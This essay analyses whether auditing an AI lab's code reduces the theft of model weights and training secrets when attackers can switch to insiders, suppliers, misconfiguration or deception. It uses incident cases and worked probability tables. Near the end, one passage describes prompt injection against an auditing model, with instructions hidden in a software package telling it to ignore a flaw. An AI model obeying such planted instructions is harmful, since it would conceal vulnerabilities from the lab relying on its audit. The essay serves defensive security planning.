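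They would also have to wait, because espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and those in the BRICKSTORM campaign for an average of 393. An intruder who got into a partner's network in April 2026 and stayed hidden for 393 days would be discovered in May 2027. Figures from the first months after an audit will therefore include more criminals who are easy to detect than spies who stay hidden, and could make the audit look more effective against spies than it was.

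Successful break-ins at AI labs by states will be too rare for statistics, so attempts and tests are more useful. A lab could record how often strangers try to get its help desk to reset a login, how many job applicants turn out to have false identities, and how often employees report an approach from someone offering money. In Mandiant's cases, operations in which North Koreans took remote IT jobs under false identities went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. In one of Talos's third-quarter cases, an employee hired under false credentials had a developer's access to code and databases.

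If such attempts rose at labs soon after an audit but not at comparable companies, and investigators traced them to groups that had previously used exploits, that would be good evidence of displacement. A lab could also hire the same professional testers before and after the audit, give them the same budget and let them choose their route. If they switched from code to the help desk, that would show which route was now easiest, and the difference in time and money spent would show how much the switch had set attackers back. No one has yet published either kind of comparison.

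## Whether auditing its code makes an AI lab safer while other routes stay open

### Losses that needed no flaw in the lab's code

AI developers have already lost trade secrets, customer data and source code in ways that a perfect audit of their own code would not have prevented.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was also setting up a company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He didn't need to break into Google's network because his job gave him access. Fox Business'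 *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports that, according to prosecutors, he took about 14,000 pages in all and disguised the transfers to avoid Google's security systems.

OpenAI lost customer data in November 2025 through Mixpanel, which analyzed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The attack on Mixpanel began with a fraudulent text message, according to Jungco's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (2025). The attacker took names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details, as OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) explains.

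In March 2026, Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code, without being attacked. It had included the code in a public release. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error". Days earlier, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. An AI system that checked release settings might have caught the packaging mistake, but an audit for flaws in the code would not have.

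In April a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had limited it to selected partners. The group combined the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of training data, and guessed where the model was. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes this account from Bloomberg. Anthropic had confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier. The group gained use of the model, which is much less valuable than having its weights.

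These cases show that the other routes work, but not how often attackers use them compared with software flaws. A spy who got in with a zero-day and stayed hidden would not appear in any court record or company announcement. The cases are also poor evidence that AI audits pushed attackers to other routes, because Ding copied the files years before such audits became common and the Mixpanel attack happened months before they did.

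### What each route costs and exposes

An attacker who loses one route will compare the others by price, how often they can retry, and what happens if they fail. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Route | Cost of an attempt | Chances to repeat it | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Low for a known flaw, very high for a zero-day | Until the lab installs a fix | The exploit, but rarely a person |
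| People, deceived from a distance | Low | Many, until employees catch on | A phone number or false account |
| People, bribed or planted | High | A few | Someone whom the police can arrest |
| Suppliers | High, but one attack can reach thousands of companies | Until someone finds the malicious code | The malicious code |
| Configuration | Almost nothing | Whenever the lab makes a new mistake | Very little |
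| Hardware | High | Few | A device and perhaps the person who placed it |

Amateurs depend on easy routes that they can try against many companies. If an audit fixes the known flaws they would have used, they can still look for exposed files or try a simple deception, but they can't afford to bribe anyone. The group that reached Mythos did better than most amateurs because one member already had some access.

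A criminal group can switch routes without learning new methods by working with a group that already uses them. Mercor's breach was linked to malicious code that a group called TeamPCP had planted in LiteLLM, a widely used software library. TeamPCP specializes in attacks through suppliers. Lapsus$, the gang that later claimed to have Mercor's data, is known for deceiving people and stealing their logins. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that security researchers think the two groups have begun to collaborate.

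Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. If such an attack costs $500,000 to prepare and reaches 1,000 companies, the attacker spends $500 per company. A lab may therefore be hit by an expensive attack even if no attacker would have paid for it to reach that lab alone.

Insiders start with access that outsiders have to gain. Copying a few files takes them little effort, and they can keep doing it, as Ding did for about eleven months. But the accounts they use are in their own names, and Ding's convictions carry maximum sentences of 10 or 15 years per count. Insiders also have fewer alternatives than a criminal group. An engineer who wants something outside the job's normal access has to deceive a colleague, exploit a flaw or take a physical risk.

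A recent criminal case may be an example of the physical risk. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room that the engineer had no authority to use. OpenAI's staff found the device about two days after someone plugged it into the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse the engineer of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. These are allegations, and a judge has granted bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi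 ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

A state agency can use every route in the table and recruit the insider too. It worries less about money than about exposure. Officers who exploit a flaw from their own country are unlikely to be arrested, but an agent inside the lab's building might be caught and questioned. When code becomes harder to exploit, a state will probably turn first to suppliers and remote deception, because these also keep its people out of reach.

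### The case that one open route is enough

On the weakest-link view, a code audit does little to protect a lab from a state agency. If deceiving an employee or tampering with a supplier's software is already easier than finding a zero-day, the audit only makes it harder to find flaws the agency wasn't going to use. Ding's theft would have been just as easy if every program at Google had been free of flaws.

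The argument is even stronger for training methods, which are much harder to contain than weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Suppliers may also know some of these methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that after the Mercor breach, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Auditing Meta's code could not have protected the information Mercor held.

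For model weights, however, the argument holds only if the easy route gives access to them. An attacker may easily find a recruiter to bribe or a press officer to deceive, but neither can normally copy a model.

### What a stolen login leaves to do

An impostor who persuades the help desk to reset a researcher's login can open whatever the researcher could. If the weights are on separate servers that only 30 people can reach, the impostor still needs one of those 30 logins, a wrong setting or a software flaw. Auditing the lab's internal code makes a software flaw much harder for the impostor to find.

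deSouza warns that AI agents can chain several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. The practical difference between a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit and one that works only from inside is therefore shrinking. If AI makes it affordable to fix minor internal flaws too, the audit removes many of the flaws that attackers could use after getting in by another route.

Supporters of the layered view also expect weaker attackers to drop out. Barth and colleagues imagine that discouraged attackers will find alternatives, "such as attacking a different organization or starting a legitimate business". At least the first alternative is plausible for criminals, but neither is plausible for an agency that wants one lab's weights.

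The agency may instead have to send or recruit people, and each attempt gives the lab a chance to discover the operation. If each employee has a 30 percent chance of reporting a bribe offer, the chance that at least one of five reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The agency could have tried five exploits with far less risk to its agents.

AI-made impersonation weakens this last point, because an agency can use a cloned voice from abroad without exposing anyone. Schneier mentions in an essay for CSO that deepfakes have already made social engineering easier. A cloned voice can help the agency get a login, but not install a device or carry a disk out, and an impostor with a login still has to complete the second step.

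Insiders who can already reach the weights pose a harder objection, because they don't need a second step. An audit helps against them only indirectly, by finding flaws in the software that records what they copy and requires a colleague's approval. Such a flaw could let them work unseen. Schneier suggests that AI agents could also watch users' behavior for signs of an attack, though he is unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from that contest. Ding's disguised transfers are a reason to be cautious about monitoring.

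The layered argument seems to fit weights better, provided the lab keeps them behind several barriers. The weakest-link argument is better for training methods, since a single researcher can reveal a good deal about them in conversation without passing any barrier.

### A worked example

The size of the gain depends on how likely each route is to succeed. Suppose a lab's chance of losing its weights in a given year is 10 percent through code, 10 percent through people, 5 percent through suppliers and 5 percent through configuration. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out hardware to keep the arithmetic short. If the routes are independent, the lab keeps its weights only when all four fail, so the chance of a loss is

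1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 26.9%

If an audit closes the code route completely, the chance is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 18.8%

The lab's chance of losing the weights in a given year falls by 8.1 percentage points instead of 10, because in 1.9 percent of years it would also have lost them through another route.

Attackers who move to the other three routes cancel this gain only if they raise the combined chance of a loss through those routes from 18.8 to 26.9 percent, an increase of about 43 percent. If they all turned to people, the chance of a loss through people would have to rise from 10 to 19 percent. If the combined chance rose by only 20 percent, to 22.5 percent, the lab would keep just over half of the gain.

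The 43 percent threshold depends heavily on the starting numbers. The table shows the same calculation for an audit that closes only half of the code route, and for one type of attacker at a time.

| Case | Code | People | Suppliers | Configuration | Loss before | Loss after | Increase that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 26.9% | 18.8% | 43% |
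| Audit closes half of the code route | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 23% |
| Amateurs only | 4% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 197% |
| A determined state agency only | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 13% |

Against amateurs, the combined chance of theft through the other routes would have to almost triple to cancel the audit's benefit, and amateurs are the attackers least able to cause such an increase. Against the state agency, the audit lowers the lab's risk by 9.6 points, slightly more than in the original example, but an increase of only 13 percent in the chance from the other routes would cancel that. The agency is also the attacker most able to switch routes, and even if it didn't, this lab would probably lose its weights within a year.

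The second row is more realistic than the first because an audit misses some flaws and leaves out much of the code a lab gets from other companies.

### When the routes are not independent

Attacks on a lab are unlikely to be spread evenly over the years. A capable agency may try every route into the lab one year, then lose interest. In the next table, each route has the same average chance as before (10, 10, 5 and 5 percent a year), but all the risk is in years when a serious attacker appears.

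| A serious attacker appears | Code, people, suppliers and configuration in such a year | Average loss with code open | With code closed | Gain (points) | Increase that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 26.9% | 18.8% | 8.1 | 43% |
| One year in two | 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 24.1% | 17.6% | 6.5 | 37% |
| One year in five | 50%, 50%, 25%, 25% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 2.8 | 20% |
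| One year in ten | 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0% |

The gain shrinks as the danger becomes more concentrated. In the last row it is zero, because any attacker who can get in through code can also get in through people. This is the weakest-link view expressed in terms of probability. For an audit to be worthless, as that view holds, the lab must face no attacker who could get in through code but not by any other route.

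An audit can be more valuable when other routes also depend on flaws in the code. Suppose half of the thefts that begin with a deceived employee need such a flaw to get from the employee's account to the weights. A perfect audit then closes the code route and also cuts the chance of theft through people from 10 to 5 percent. The overall chance of theft falls from 26.9 to 14.3 percent, and the remaining routes would have to become 89 percent more dangerous to cancel the gain.

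The supplier and configuration routes can be linked too. On March 31, 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used software library, and an automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traces the problem to a misconfiguration of this process, which was not tied to a fixed version of a component and had no waiting period for newly released packages. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data or altered its software, but it replaced the certificate that proves its apps are genuine. The compromise affected OpenAI only because of its own settings, so better settings would have reduced the danger from suppliers too.

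Information stolen in one breach can also help attackers carry out another. The people who gained access to Mythos used information from the Mercor breach, and OpenAI warned its customers that criminals could use the Mixpanel data to write convincing phishing messages.

Both kinds of dependence probably apply to an AI lab. The danger is likely to be concentrated when the attackers are states, and attackers are likely to need a second step wherever the weights are well separated from ordinary accounts. A lab can measure how often that step is needed by giving professional testers an employee's login and counting how often they need a software flaw to get further. If they almost never do, the lab should expect little from auditing its code until it has separated the weights better.

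### How an audit could leave a lab worse off

An audit can do harm if the lab neglects other defences to carry it out. Suppose an audit lowers the chance of a loss through code from 10 to 5 percent, but the lab cuts the help desk's training and identity checks to free up staff for the fixes. If the chance of a loss through people then rises from 10 to 16 percent, the overall chance rises from 26.9 to 28.0 percent. The overall chance falls only if the chance through people stays below about 14.7 percent.

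Managers who believe their code is secure may also take more risks. They might connect the servers that hold the model weights to more internal tools, or give more employees access to those servers, because the software that controls access has passed every test. This is a guess about how managers behave, but it seems plausible at a company in a hurry.

An attacker may move to a method that is harder to notice. A failed exploit can crash a program and leave a trace, while a recruited employee who opens permitted files appears to be doing normal work. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting in through code, and the lab expels half of such intruders before they copy the weights, so the chance of theft is 10 percent. After the audit, the attacker tries to recruit an employee instead. This works only 12 percent of the time, but the lab catches only a tenth of recruits in time,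 so the chance of theft rises to 10.8 percent. The lab would have fewer intrusions but more thefts, and its managers might well conclude from the incident reports that security had improved.

Hardening code can also increase the danger from suppliers, because keeping up with newly discovered flaws requires a lab to install other companies' updates quickly, and those updates may be malicious. DeSouza describes this as a conflict between updating immediately and staying with versions the organization already trusts. Waiting a few days gives other people time to discover a poisoned package, but leaves known flaws open while attackers study the patches. The lab can reduce the conflict by installing urgent security fixes as soon as it has checked where they came from, and delaying all other updates.

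The auditing system is itself a target. Schneier expects attackers to try to influence defensive AI and corrupt its output. One method is prompt injection, which places instructions meant to take control of a model in text the model reads. An attacker could hide instructions in a software package that tell the auditing model to ignore a particular flaw. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever fully solve this problem.

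The shift could also hurt people, as it did when terrorists turned from fortified US embassies to diplomats outside them. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists extortion alongside bribes and insider threats in its summary of RAND's attack categories. An agency that can no longer find a flaw in the code might threaten an employee's family. The lab could then still lose its weights, and the family would be harmed too. Nothing suggests that this is a likely response to better code, but a lab that counts only stolen files would miss this harm.

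Diverting budget to the audit is probably the most common of these dangers, because security teams are usually short of people. It is also the easiest to avoid, by giving the audit its own money and staff.

### Limits on loss by any route

Some measures work after the attacker has got in, so the route the attacker took matters less. If a lab could stop half of all thefts at this stage, the chance of a loss in the original example would fall from 26.9 to 13.4 percent. Closing the code route completely would lower it only to 18.8 percent, and doing both would lower it to 9.4 percent.

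RAND recommends that labs reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Suppose 500 employees can copy them, and each has a 0.02 percent chance a year of doing so for an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 9.5 percent a year. With 50 employees, it is 1.0 percent. If a foreign agency concentrated on those 50 and tripled the risk from each, the total would still be only 3.0 percent. Reducing access also helps against impostors, who would have fewer useful logins to steal.

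A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and its servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying it over the network takes 200 days. The intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign went unnoticed for nearly twice as long, an average of 393 days. To make the copy take 393 days, the cap would have to be about 5 gigabytes a day. At 1 gigabyte a day, the copy would take more than five years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

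Without such limits, large amounts of data can leave quickly. Lapsus$ claims to have taken as much as 4 terabytes from Mercor. That may be an exaggeration, but 4 terabytes would be enough for two copies of the model in this example. A cap does nothing against someone who walks out with a storage drive. It also does little to protect training methods. Ding's 14,000 pages would probably have fitted within a limit of 10 gigabytes a day.

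DeSouza recommends dividing networks into segments so that an intruder who takes over one device can't easily reach the rest. He also advises organizations to block unnecessary outgoing connections from network devices and to investigate any attempt to make one. An intruder who steals data has to send it somewhere, so a router that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address is suspicious whether the intruder got in through a zero-day or with a stolen password.

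Labs can also share less data with suppliers. This won't stop a supplier's employee from trusting a fraudulent text message, but it limits what an attacker can steal through that employee's computer. The attacker who broke into Mixpanel got no chats or passwords belonging to OpenAI's customers.

Most of these limits depend on software. One program enforces the cap, another checks who may open the weights, and a third records what those people do. A flaw in any of these programs could equally help a spy, a bribed employee or an impostor. A lab that can't fix everything at once should therefore audit them first, even though outsiders can't reach most of them directly.
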